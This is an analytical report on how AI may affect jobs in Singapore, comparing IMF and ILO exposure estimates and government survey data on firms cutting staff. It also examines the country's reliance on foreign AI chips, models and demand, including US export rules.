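Nobody can measure in advance how many people in a country will lose their jobs to AI, so governments quote estimates of exposure, the extent to which AI could technically perform or assist the tasks of a job. Two international organisations have made estimates for Singapore. One put about 77 per cent of workers in highly exposed jobs, and the other put 42 per cent in jobs with more than minimal exposure. A government survey found that about 6 per cent of firms using AI had cut staff. The three figures are compatible because the two estimates measure exposure in different ways, while the survey counts firms that have already cut staff.

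A payroll clerk's job is exposed to AI if software could work out salaries and answer questions about payslips. Complementarity is the extent to which AI is likely to assist the people in an occupation rather than replace them. The clerk's job has low complementarity if employers would let the software run on its own. Adoption begins when an employer starts using the software. Displacement happens only if the clerk then loses the job. The employer may instead give the clerk other work, or keep all its clerks and not replace the next one who retires. Preparedness is a country's readiness to adopt AI and adjust to it, judged by infrastructure, skills, innovation and rules.

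### How the IMF scores an occupation

The 77 per cent figure comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *Impact of AI on Singapore's Labor Market* (Khan, 2024), which applied a method that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. The method starts with 10 applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, and 52 mental and physical human abilities. The abilities come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by the abilities they require. Felten and his colleagues asked gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform whether each application was related to each ability or could be used for it. They used the answers to give each pair of application i and ability j a relatedness score, x_ij.

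An ability's exposure is the sum of its scores across the 10 applications:

A_j = Σ x_ij, for i = 1 to 10

An occupation's exposure is then an average of these sums, weighted by each ability's prevalence in the job (L) and its importance to the job (I):

exposure of occupation k = Σ (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ (L_jk × I_jk)

A small invented example with three applications and three abilities shows how the calculation works. The first step is to add up the relatedness scores.

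| Ability | Language modelling | Image recognition | Speech recognition | A_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Near vision | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Manual dexterity | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

This example uses two occupations, an insurance claims clerk and a hospital doctor. Each weight is prevalence times importance, both scored from 1 to 5.

| Ability | A_j | Clerk's weight | Doctor's weight |
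|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 1.5 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Near vision | 0.9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Manual dexterity | 0.2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| **Exposure** | | **1.28** | **1.03** |

The clerk's score is (20 × 1.5 + 9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2) / 30 = 1.28. The doctor reads as much as the clerk but also examines and treats patients, which lowers the doctor's score to 1.03. A furniture mover whose work was nearly all manual dexterity would score little more than 0.2.

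### Adding complementarity

An exposure score does not distinguish jobs that AI might help people do, such as a doctor's, from jobs it might replace, such as a clerk's. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a separate measure of complementarity, built from two other parts of O*NET. The first describes the context of the work, such as how serious a mistake would be, because society is unlikely to let AI fly an airliner or diagnose a disease unsupervised, even if it could. The second records how much education and training a job requires, on the theory that people who train for years have more opportunity to learn to work with AI.

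Suppose the clerk scores 0.46 for complementarity and the doctor 0.64. Khan compares each occupation with the median of all occupations, first on exposure and then on complementarity. If the medians are 0.80 and 0.55, both jobs count as highly exposed, but only the doctor's has high complementarity. Khan expects workers in jobs like the doctor's to become more productive if they have the right skills and tools, and sees a greater risk of replacement for workers in jobs like the clerk's. Complementarity matters less for jobs below the exposure median, such as the furniture mover's, because AI has little effect on the work.

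Because the measure splits occupations at the median exposure score, about half of them always count as highly exposed, and a country's percentage depends on how many of its people work in that half. If better models doubled every occupation's score, the median would double too and Singapore's figure would not change. A job just above the median also counts as much as one at the top. The 77 per cent figure is therefore useful for comparing the kinds of jobs Singaporeans have with those of people elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to how much of their work AI can do.

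Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the complementarity score. They used their own judgement to choose the relevant work contexts. They also expect the measure to become less useful as AI grows more accurate and people trust it more, because employers may then let it work alone even in responsible jobs. Not everyone in a high-scoring occupation is protected, since a lawyer who can't use the new tools, for example, may lose work to one who can.

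### The IMF's results for Singapore

Khan applied the scores to Singapore's 2022 labour force survey and found that 77 per cent of employed residents work in highly exposed occupations. The IMF estimates the share at 60 per cent for advanced economies, 40 per cent for emerging markets and 26 per cent for low-income countries. Singapore's share is high mainly because only about 23 per cent of its resident workers have low-skilled jobs. Its highly exposed workers are split almost evenly between high- and low-complementarity occupations, but the split differs by sex and age.

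| Employed residents | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.9% | 38.6% |
| Men | 44% | 29% |
| Women | 33% | 49% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | About 20% | About 50% |

The high-complementarity group consists mainly of managers, teachers, and professionals in science, engineering, health and law. The other group includes clerks, some sales workers, and professionals in business, administration and information technology. Khan traces much of the difference between the sexes to a few occupations. Clerical support jobs employ 15 per cent of working women and 4 per cent of working men. Managers make up 20 per cent of working men and 16 per cent of working women.

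The age result is weaker because the data allowed Khan to compare only two groups. The younger group makes up about 6 per cent of workers, typically students in casual or part-time jobs. For example, a 23-year-old cashier who is finishing a law degree counts as a sales worker. The figures are therefore of little use for assessing graduates in their late twenties, whose entry-level jobs worried members of parliament in the May debate. Khan also cites early experiments in which generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images, helped less experienced workers in writing, coding and call centres, which might offset some of the risk.

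Exposure could also widen income gaps. Pizzinelli and colleagues studied six countries, not including Singapore, and found that low-complementarity jobs were spread fairly evenly across the income distribution, while high-complementarity jobs were concentrated at the top. If Singapore is similar, people at every income level face the risk of replacement, but the best-paid stand to gain most.

### Why the ILO's figure is lower

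The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, reported in July 2026 that 42.2 per cent of employment in Singapore is in occupations with more than minimal exposure to generative AI (*Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN*). This is the highest share among the nine members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) with data, well ahead of the Philippines at 28.1 per cent. Only 6.3 per cent of Singapore's employment is in the top category of exposure.

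| | IMF | ILO |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10 applications of AI | Generative AI |
| What researchers score | Abilities that a job requires | Tasks that a job consists of |
| Dividing line | The median occupation | Fixed categories, from no exposure to high |
| Workers | Employed residents, 2022 | Total employment, 2023 |
| Singapore | About 77% highly exposed | 42.2% above minimal, 6.3% high |

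Differences in the dividing line and in whether a method scores abilities or tasks probably explain most of the gap. A hospital doctor needs written comprehension all day, so the IMF method gives the job a high score. But suppose the doctor performs 20 tasks and generative AI could do much of only three, such as drafting referral letters. A method that scores tasks would then put the job in a low category. The IMF figure is also broader because it covers image recognition and other kinds of AI that don't generate text.

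The figure may also depend on which workers are counted. The ILO gives it as a share of total employment. If that total includes foreign workers, many of whom build flats or repair ships, counting them would lower the percentage further.

The two estimates differ much more on the level of exposure than on who is exposed. Both find that exposure is higher in Singapore than in its neighbours and that clerical workers are among the most exposed. The ILO also finds that women in ASEAN are about twice as likely as men to work in the most exposed occupations, which fits Khan's result. It finds little difference between young and older workers across the region, but its breakdown by age leaves out Singapore. A minister can therefore be fairly confident about which groups to watch. It would be a misreading to cite the IMF study as showing that three-quarters of jobs are at risk, or the ILO's as showing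 that only 6 per cent are exposed.

### What the scores leave out

Felten and his colleagues chose their list of AI applications before ChatGPT existed. It includes abstract strategy games, real-time video games and recognising musical instruments, and the formula gives each as much weight as language modelling. Nothing on the list corresponds to an agent that can spend hours writing and testing software. The scores also reflect what gig workers believed about AI rather than what any model could do.

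Because Khan's categories depend only on whether an occupation is above or below the median, relying on old AI applications would distort the 77 per cent figure only if newer AI moved many occupations across it. Most office jobs are already above the median, so the figure may still be fairly accurate. The even split by complementarity is more likely to be out of date, because it depends on what employers will let AI do unsupervised, and agents have changed that quickly.

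O*NET describes American jobs. A clerk in a ten-person Singaporean trading firm may also greet customers, chase deliveries and translate for the boss, while the American entry describes someone who processes forms. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they compare countries by their mix of occupations and ignore such differences in what the same job involves.

The scores also treat an occupation's tasks as fixed, but employers rearrange work when they adopt AI. If a bank gives report-writing to a model and asks its analysts to spend the time with clients, the job keeps its title but needs different abilities. Almost a fifth of the Singaporean firms piloting or using AI say they have redesigned jobs, so for some workers the job descriptions behind the scores are already out of date.

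Khan's figures cover only residents (citizens and permanent residents), although foreigners hold roughly two in five jobs in Singapore. If, for illustration, 30 per cent of foreign workers had highly exposed jobs, the share for the whole workforce would be 0.6 × 77 + 0.4 × 30, or about 58 per cent, close to the average for advanced economies. Leaving foreigners out makes sense for a government concerned about its own citizens, but it exaggerates the contrast with countries where migrants do less of the manual work. Neither estimate counts jobs that depend on foreign customers, who may adopt AI before Singaporean firms do.

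### What 6 per cent of firms means

Exposure describes what could happen, and the best source on what has happened so far in Singapore's firms is a survey that the Ministry of Manpower conducted between January and March 2026. It covered 2,560 private establishments employing 486,600 workers. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports that 28.5 per cent of firms had "adopted" AI, a term the ministry defined broadly. Ministers round the figure to three in ten.

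| Stage | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Not started | 71.5% |
| Planning to use AI | 7.4% |
| Piloting or testing it | 6.0% |
| Employees actively use it | 11.3% |
| Built into the firm's processes | 3.8% |

A quarter of the firms counted as "adopters" were only planning to use AI. The rest, 21.1 per cent of firms, were piloting or using it, and about 15 per cent of firms had moved beyond a pilot.

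The survey's most quoted result is that 6.2 per cent of firms reduced headcount after adopting AI. Tan See Leng, then the manpower minister, described this figure as a share of two different groups in his *Response Speech at Motion* in May. He first told Parliament that about 6 per cent "of firms in Singapore" had cut headcount because of AI, and later that about 6 per cent of firms that had adopted AI had done so. The confusion began in his ministry, because the highlights of Soon's report and the Ministry of Manpower's *Inaugural Release of Report on Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* both say only "6.2% of firms".

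A note under the relevant chart in Soon's report specifies that the figure covers the 21.1 per cent of firms that were piloting AI, had built it into their processes or had employees actively using it. The Online Citizen's *Singapore retrenchments rise to 3,830 in 1Q2026* (2026) shows that the ministry's labour market report in June used the same base. The choice of base greatly changes the result for the whole economy.

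| If 6.2% is a share of | Firms that cut headcount, per 1,000 firms |
|---|---|
| All firms | 62 |
| All "adopters", including those only planning | 18 |
| Firms piloting or using AI (the correct base) | 13 |

Tan's first version therefore overstated almost fivefold the number of firms cutting staff, which weakened his own case that AI was mostly helping workers. If 6.2 per cent of all firms had cut staff because of AI, that would be almost three in ten of those piloting or using it. His second version was nearly right, but he had just described adopters as about three in ten firms, a group that includes firms only planning to use AI.

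The correct figure is reassuring about early 2026 but less so about the future. If every firm used AI and cut staff at the same rate as current users, the 13 in 1,000 would rise to 62 in 1,000. Later adopters may behave differently, and firms may cut more once they move beyond pilots.

Soon's report gives no margin of error. If the sample had the same mix of firms as the economy, about 540 of the sampled firms would have been piloting or using AI, and about 33 of those would have cut staff. This implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 8 per cent for the share that cut staff. The interval is probably a little narrower, because the average firm in the sample had 190 workers and large firms are more likely to use AI, so the sample probably included more than 540 firms piloting or using it.

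A larger problem is that the survey counts firms rather than jobs. A design studio that lets one person go counts as much as a bank that lets 500 go. In August Sanjeev Tiwari, the union leader and Nominated MP, asked for the outcomes broken down by firm size. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Breakdown of AI adopting firms* (2026) instead gave adoption rates, which ranged from 27.2 per cent of firms with under 200 employees to 76.4 per cent of those with more than 500. It added that larger firms were more likely to report outcomes such as redesigned jobs, but gave no figures for job cuts or any other outcome by size. The survey had collected the data he asked for, so the ministry could presumably have provided it with a warning about small samples.

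AI can also affect jobs in ways other than reducing headcount. In the same group of firms, 8.5 per cent reported lower hiring, 13.9 per cent had created AI-related jobs and 18.9 per cent had redesigned roles. Lower hiring hurts people looking for work, especially new graduates, and does not appear in layoff statistics.

### Growth without productivity

A second government study used company records instead of asking managers. Sarah Liu, an economist at IMDA, identified firms that use AI from their online job advertisements and linked them to administrative data. Her article appeared in the trade ministry's *Economic Survey of Singapore* (2026), and NTU's *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026) summarises the results. A year after adopting AI, firms' revenue was up 16 per cent and employment was up 8 per cent, but productivity and profit had not yet risen. Liu said some people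 may still have lost jobs, but that new hiring more than made up for it.

The study supports the survey's finding that AI has not yet caused widespread job cuts. However, firms that advertise for AI skills were often expanding anyway, so AI may not have caused all of their growth. Data from job advertisements also leave out firms whose existing staff start using a chatbot. And firms that use AI may be growing by taking business from competitors, whose job losses would not appear in the adopters' figures.

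In Soon's survey, 70.7 per cent of firms piloting or using AI said its main effect on their employees' work was higher productivity, but Liu found no measurable gain. Managers may be noticing that individual tasks take less time, while the firm is still paying for software, training and new staff. They may also be reporting the gains they hoped for when they bought the tools. Company accounts are better evidence of productivity than managers' impressions.

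### A prepared country with cautious firms

Singapore's adoption of AI is modest for a country that scores so well on preparedness. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index rates 174 countries in four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Khan reports that Singapore excels in all four, but Soon reports that its firms trail those of Denmark, Finland and Sweden in adopting AI.

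Countries define adoption differently, so comparisons like this need care. Hong Kong's 41 per cent, for example, also includes firms that only plan to use AI. Still, a national index would miss most of the barriers that Singaporean firms report. About 45 per cent cite high costs and 42 per cent a lack of skilled staff, while more than half of the largest firms struggle to connect AI to their existing systems. A country can have good broadband and sound rules while a 30-person wholesaler has no one who can link a model to its stock records. None of the index's four headings covers whether officials can judge what a frontier model can do, so a high score is also weak evidence that the government understands AI.

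### Layoffs, hiring and everyday use

Layoffs in Singapore rose from 3,830 in the first quarter of 2026 to 4,620 in the second, according to AsiaOne's *Retrenchments rise in Q2 as firms restructure* (2026). Lim (2026), in *Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026*, reports 4,800 in the third quarter, the most since late 2020 but still only 2 in every 1,000 employees. Total employment grew by 27,700 in the same quarter. In September, 42.3 per cent of firms planned to hire within three months, up from 30.5 per cent in August, though the figure had been higher in July.

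Conditions are less favourable for people looking for work. Employers had 73,300 unfilled posts in March 2026, about 4,400 fewer than three months earlier (Salim, 2026, *More retrenchments in Singapore in Q1 of 2026 as job vacancies drop*). Vacancies fell again in the second quarter, when fewer laid-off workers found new jobs (CNA, 2026, *Singapore retrenchments rise sharply in Q2 amid falling vacancies*).

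Layoffs have stayed high in information and communications, where 74 per cent of firms have adopted AI by the ministry's broad definition, and in financial services, where 56 per cent have. CNA's *Singapore retrenchments climb in Q1* (2026) also reports a sharper rise in layoffs among degree holders, which the ministry attributed to restructuring in knowledge-intensive industries. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were starting to replace professional work. But the same industries sell much of their output abroad, so weaker foreign demand or a head office's decision to move a team would look similar in the data.

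Employment growth doesn't settle the question either. Lim reports that foreigners accounted for most of it, mainly in construction and manufacturing, and that essential and public services drove the growth among residents. Total employment could therefore rise because of construction even if office hiring fell.

The annual labour force figures, which the ministry released on 27 November, are a better test of whether professionals are in trouble, and they mostly count against the idea. Unemployment among professionals, managers, executives and technicians was 2.7 per cent, almost unchanged from 2025, while among all other workers it rose from 2.8 to 3.5 per cent. Professional and managerial jobs grew to 65.2 per cent of resident employment (Salim, 2026, *Real incomes in S’pore rise but at slower pace in 2026*). The ministry called the labour market "resilient" despite "signs of moderation"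 (Tan, 2026, *Real income growth slows, non-PMET unemployment up*).

These figures do not rule out AI as a cause, because the non-professional group combines clerks, whom both the IMF and the ILO consider highly exposed, with cleaners and drivers, who are barely exposed. The ministry attributes the increase to older workers' difficulty in finding jobs. That may be right, but those workers could include clerks whose employers have automated invoicing.

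Who uses AI also doesn't closely match who is exposed to it. In a 2026 survey by the payroll company ADP, 56 per cent of workers in Singapore used AI several times a week and 23 per cent used it daily, TechNode Global reports. That is more use than the 21 per cent of firms piloting or using AI would suggest, partly because large firms employ many people and perhaps because some workers use chatbots that their employers don't count. Workers aged 18 to 26 were the least likely to use AI daily, at 20 per cent. Across ASEAN, the ILO found that people used Anthropic's Claude most for computing and mathematical work and relatively little for office administration, though administrative jobs are among the most exposed. One company's chatbot isn't representative of all AI use, but the pattern suggests that adoption has so far followed digital skills more than exposure.

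Singapore's layoff statistics cannot yet isolate AI as a cause. According to People Matters' *Singapore to review how AI and automation are captured in retrenchment data*, Jasmin Lau, by then the acting manpower minister, told Parliament in August that firms usually introduce AI as part of a wider restructuring, and that her ministry was reviewing how it records AI's role in layoffs. Adding "AI" to the list of reasons an employer can give would help a little, but some employers would like to cite AI so that investors think them innovative, and others would rather not tell staff that software replaced their colleagues. Such explanations are also hard for outsiders to check, as with GovTech's denial that AI caused its own layoffs.

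Tracking employment by occupation and age doesn't require asking employers for their motives. The ILO did this for three other ASEAN countries and found that in the Philippines and Thailand, but not in Vietnam, employment in highly exposed occupations fell faster among young people than overall. Youth unemployment in the two countries with declines did not rise to match, so young people may have found other work or stayed in education. The ILO warns that the trends don't prove AI was the cause. In Singapore, a quarterly count of the clerks, programmers and junior analysts firms hire, broken down by age, would give earlier warning of displacement than the layoff total, and only the government has the records to produce one.

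## Dependence on foreign chips, models and demand

Decisions made in Washington, Beijing or San Francisco could lead to job losses in Singapore even if no local employer replaced anyone with AI. Singapore buys its best AI chips and models abroad, and much of its recent growth comes from selling to the companies that build data centres. A country is dependent when it relies on foreign supplies or customers that would be hard to replace. Trade alone does not make a country dependent. Singapore imports its rice, but an importer who loses a Thai supplier can usually buy from Vietnam or India within weeks.

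Measuring a country's dependence requires knowing how much it imports or exports, how concentrated its suppliers or customers are, and how long it would take to replace them. The replacement times below are rough estimates because Singapore has not had to make such replacements.

| What Singapore relies on | How much | How concentrated | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Imports all of the most advanced ones | Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all | Years |
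| Cloud computing for AI | American companies run most of it, even inside Singapore | A handful of companies | Months |
| Frontier models | Imports all of them | Mainly three American developers | Hours for a chatbot, months for a tested system |
| Foreign demand for electronics | Technology industries supply most of 2026's growth | Spending by a few large cloud companies | Years |
| Foreign demand for services | Large, especially in finance, shipping and business services | Many customers in many countries | Varies by industry |

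Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

A bank that buys 70 per cent of its AI services from one developer, 20 per cent from a second and 10 per cent from a third has a concentration score of 0.54, the sum of the squared shares (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Splitting the business equally would lower the score to 0.33, which helps if one developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. But if all three are American and the US government orders them to stop supplying it, the bank loses them all at once. For that risk, they count as a single supplier and the score is 1.

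Chips are the hardest of the five to replace. Singapore has large chip factories, but they make memory and older types of chip rather than the processors that train and run frontier models. Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore also overstate how much hardware the country receives. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18 per cent of its revenue but shipped less than 2 per cent there, because multinational companies often pay through a Singapore office for goods they use elsewhere.

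### How much growth comes from AI spending

Singapore's economy grew by 6.1 per cent year on year in the third quarter of 2026. The trade ministry now expects growth of around 6 per cent for the year, Oh (2026) reports in *Singapore raises 2026 growth forecast to ‘around 6%’*. In August the ministry had raised its forecast from 2–4 per cent to 4.5–5.5 per cent. The same day, the trade agency raised its forecast for growth in non-oil domestic exports (goods made in Singapore) from 3–5 per cent to 14–16 per cent, according to The Star's *MAS survey points to stronger 2026 rebound* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, those exports were 27.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, CNA's *Singapore’s non-oil exports see record 45.8% rise in Q3* (2026) reported. Forecasters did not foresee how large this year's rise would be, and they could also fail to foresee a downturn.

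The best official indication of AI's share of growth is the Monetary Authority of Singapore's forecast that technology industries will supply the bulk of growth in 2026, up from about half in 2025, according to Business Today's *AI Boom To Keep Singapore Economy Firm Despite Oil And Tariff Risks* (2026). If "the bulk" means more than half, technology would contribute over three of the expected six percentage points of growth. That figure includes some ordinary consumer electronics, but it leaves out bankers and lawyers whose clients are spending on AI.

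Export figures are a poorer guide. Xinhua's *Singapore's non-oil domestic exports jump 79.8 pct in October on AI demand* (2026) credits AI in its headline, but electronics exports rose by 73.9 per cent and other exports by 81.9 per cent. For the total to rise by 79.8 per cent, electronics must have made up about 26 per cent of these exports a year earlier. They therefore contributed about 19 of the 79.8 percentage points, or a quarter. *S'pore's key exports surge 79.8% in October* (Chiang, 2026) lists the other sources of growth, including pharmaceuticals, specialised machinery, and structures for ships and boats, which leave in large, irregular shipments. Some of the machinery may be for chip factories, so part of its growth could still reflect AI demand.

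Re-exports of electronics, which pass through Singapore with little change, rose by 69.1 per cent in October. A trader who buys a server for US$300,000 and sells it on for US$306,000 adds US$300,000 to imports and more than that to exports, but only US$6,000 to the economy. The Monetary Authority's figure avoids this problem because it measures growth in gross domestic product, which counts only the value added in Singapore.

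Services exports are growing more slowly than merchandise exports, at 10.2 per cent against 25.2 per cent, according to *Economic Survey of Singapore Second Quarter 2026* (2026). But services exports should be steadier because their customers are more varied.

Most forecasters expect AI spending to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. The ministry predicts GDP growth of 2.5 to 4.5 per cent. The bank UOB expects the second half of the year to be weaker as the largest cloud companies increase their investment more slowly, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's 2027 GDP growth seen moderating as AI boom normalizes* (2026). A fall in spending would be much more serious. Suppose technology industries make up a fifth of the economy and grow by 20 per cent while everything else grows by 2.5 per cent. Total growth is then 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 6 per cent. If technology output shrank by 10 per cent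 instead, and nothing else changed, total growth would be zero.

Singapore's economy grew by about 9 per cent in 2000 but shrank by about 1 per cent in 2001, when the dotcom boom ended and world demand for electronics collapsed.

In September Saktiandi Supaat, a PAP member of parliament, asked whether the government had assessed how sensitive growth was to a slowdown in AI spending. Tan See Leng, by then a minister for trade and industry, named the industries at risk and assured members that the economy was "well diversified", but gave no estimate. The main reason to doubt that assurance is in the same answer, published as the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of global AI capital expenditure* (2026), where Tan warned that a sudden fall in AI spending could set off sharp corrections in financial markets and weaken the world economy. Singapore's banks, property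 companies and professional firms are in different industries from its chip factories, but all of them would suffer in a financial crisis. The Monetary Authority had warned in July that a pullback "could sharply weaken global growth", according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore growth to hold firm but AI boom a ‘major uncertainty’* (2026).

### The American chip rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. The Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the risk that somebody will pass the chips on to China. Chips for companies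 with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports them. Suppliers can therefore keep sending chips to Google's Singapore data centres without a licence, but they need one to sell the same chips to a Singaporean bank or university.

The rule also covers renting. American law already required a licence to sell these chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer was in Singapore, but such a company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. Suppliers now also need a licence when they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give such companies a "significant" amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's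 H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk penalties, which could include restrictions on their exports to the United States. This ties Singapore's chip supply to its export sales, because the United States is the largest market for its non-oil domestic exports.

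The immediate damage looks limited. Selena Ling, chief economist at the Singaporean bank OCBC, told Chiang that American cloud companies and tenants who would probably qualify for the exemption run most of Singapore's AI computing. She saw more risk for non-American cloud companies, trading firms, and anyone renting capacity to clients linked to China. This part of the market is small, but it includes most of the computing that Singaporeans own. Singapore now needs American permission to buy the chips that would make it less dependent on American cloud companies.

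Singapore's ministers have avoided a public quarrel. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). The government also said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

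The American suspicion has some basis. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and it is still investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company (Stan 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). These cases show that diversion through Singapore is a real risk and that its authorities act on it. The rule may still change, because the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

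### Chinese controls and developers' own limits

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's October 2026 article *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts anything already public through open releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open releases. Until the list is final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's October 2026 analysis *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

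The draft makes little difference to Singaporean users today but could matter a good deal later. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model from Alibaba or Moonshot can keep using it, but the next version might arrive late, or only as a service on Chinese servers, which few banks or ministries would trust with their data. Beijing says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, but the licensing system does not exist yet, so officials in Singapore can't plan around it.

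Developers can restrict access without any government telling them to. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is generally available, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Since 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned firms, wherever they operate, which excludes the Singapore subsidiaries of many Chinese companies.

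These limits are often reasonable, because giving everyone a model that can break into company networks would be reckless. But a bank's security team has to show a foreign company that it should have the more capable version, and the bank's own regulator has no say in the decision.

### Six months without a main supplier

Suppose an American developer stops serving all customers in Singapore for six months, including through cloud platforms that resell its models, while other developers operate as usual. This is plausible, since American export controls took an Anthropic model offline in mid-2026. The withdrawal would affect many people. A government report found that 86 per cent of workers used AI at work in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). For many of them, though, another chatbot would do nearly as well.

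Suppose a bank used the missing model to draft letters and sort alerts about suspicious payments. Staff can switch to another chatbot for letters within hours. Replacing the model for alerts is harder, because the bank has to show that the new one does not clear payments it should stop. Suppose the bank gets 2,000 alerts a day, and the old model safely closed 1,200 of them, leaving 800 for investigators who can handle 1,000. Without the model, 1,000 alerts a day go unexamined, and if testing a replacement takes 40 working days, the backlog reaches 40,000. The new model then closes 1,200 alerts a day, as the old one did, and the investigators can use their spare capacity to clear 200 a day from the backlog. That takes another 200 working days, or about ten months, so the bank is still working through the backlog long after the original supplier returns.

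A public agency that uses the model to answer questions about benefits would probably cope better, because officers could answer them instead, though people would wait longer. It could switch to another model for English answers within days, but would have to check the new model's Malay, Mandarin and Tamil answers before trusting them. At GovTech, where many officers use Anthropic's coding tool, losing access to it would slow new projects but would not bring down Singpass, because software that a model helped to write runs without the model. Agencies should therefore distinguish between services that call a model every time someone uses them and those that needed one only during development. The danger will grow if agencies cut the staff who can do the work by hand.

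The government's testing team spends the least money on the developer but suffers the most lasting loss when access is cut. A bank can use any model that sorts alerts well enough, but the testers need this one because their job is to find out what it can do. If they had also used it to judge other models' answers, they would have to repeat old tests with a new judge before they could compare results. Meanwhile, the developer might release a much more capable model. Open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tests, so criminals might be able to download a model with similar abilities before Singapore's testers regained access and could examine those abilities. Until then, the team could read British reports but not put its own questions to the model.

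If the US government ordered every American developer to cut off service, the bank would lose both its suppliers. The remaining options would be Chinese services, a few smaller developers elsewhere, and open-weight models run on computers in Singapore, most of which American companies also own. The digital ministry has not said how far behind the frontier Singapore could acceptably fall. The cases of the bank and the agency suggest that a single limit would not be enough, because many services could manage with a model a year out of date, but the people defending networks against the newest models could not.

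### What each remedy costs and leaves undone

| Remedy | Main cost | Delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Duplicate contracts and testing | Weeks to months | One government can stop them all |
| Open-weight models | Servers and engineers | Months | Older abilities, and no guarantee of new releases |
| Regional models such as SEA-LION | Tens of millions of dollars | Already available | Well short of the frontier, and built on foreign models |
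| Domestic computing | Chips, land and electricity | Months for a small reserve, years for large sites | Imported chips and fuel |
| Alignment with one bloc | Lost trade and trust with the other | Uncertain | The chosen partner can change its rules |

Using several suppliers is the cheapest protection, but also the easiest to do badly. A contract with a second developer is worth little if nobody has tested its model on the bank's alerts. If the bank in the example above had run both models side by side, it could have switched in a day or two instead of two months, with almost no backlog. However, it would have had to test every update twice.

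Open-weight models give protection that no service contract can, because the developer cannot take back a copy. Running one requires enough memory to hold its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The memory needed, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each therefore needs about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, provides 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for users' requests. A bank can easily afford such a server, but it also needs engineers to keep it working and to add the safeguards that a commercial developer would normally provide. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a company that adopts them to reduce its dependence on the United States becomes more dependent on China for updates.

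SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a national research programme. The government announced S$70 million for this kind of work in 2023, a tiny fraction of what frontier developers spend. The models can handle regional languages and local references better than larger ones, which would help the agency answering questions about benefits. Recent versions start from open-weight models by Google and Alibaba and train them further. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it means that SEA-LION cannot stay current for long if foreign developers stop publishing their models. The testing team also could not use it to find out what the next frontier model can do.

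Singapore's shortage of land and energy limits how much computing it can add. The government paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, when data centres already used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity. In 2024 it planned to add at least 300 megawatts of capacity to the existing total of about 1,400. The largest American AI sites are designed for a gigawatt or more each, so Singapore won't compete in training frontier models. Nearly all its electricity comes from imported gas, which a supplier can also cut off.

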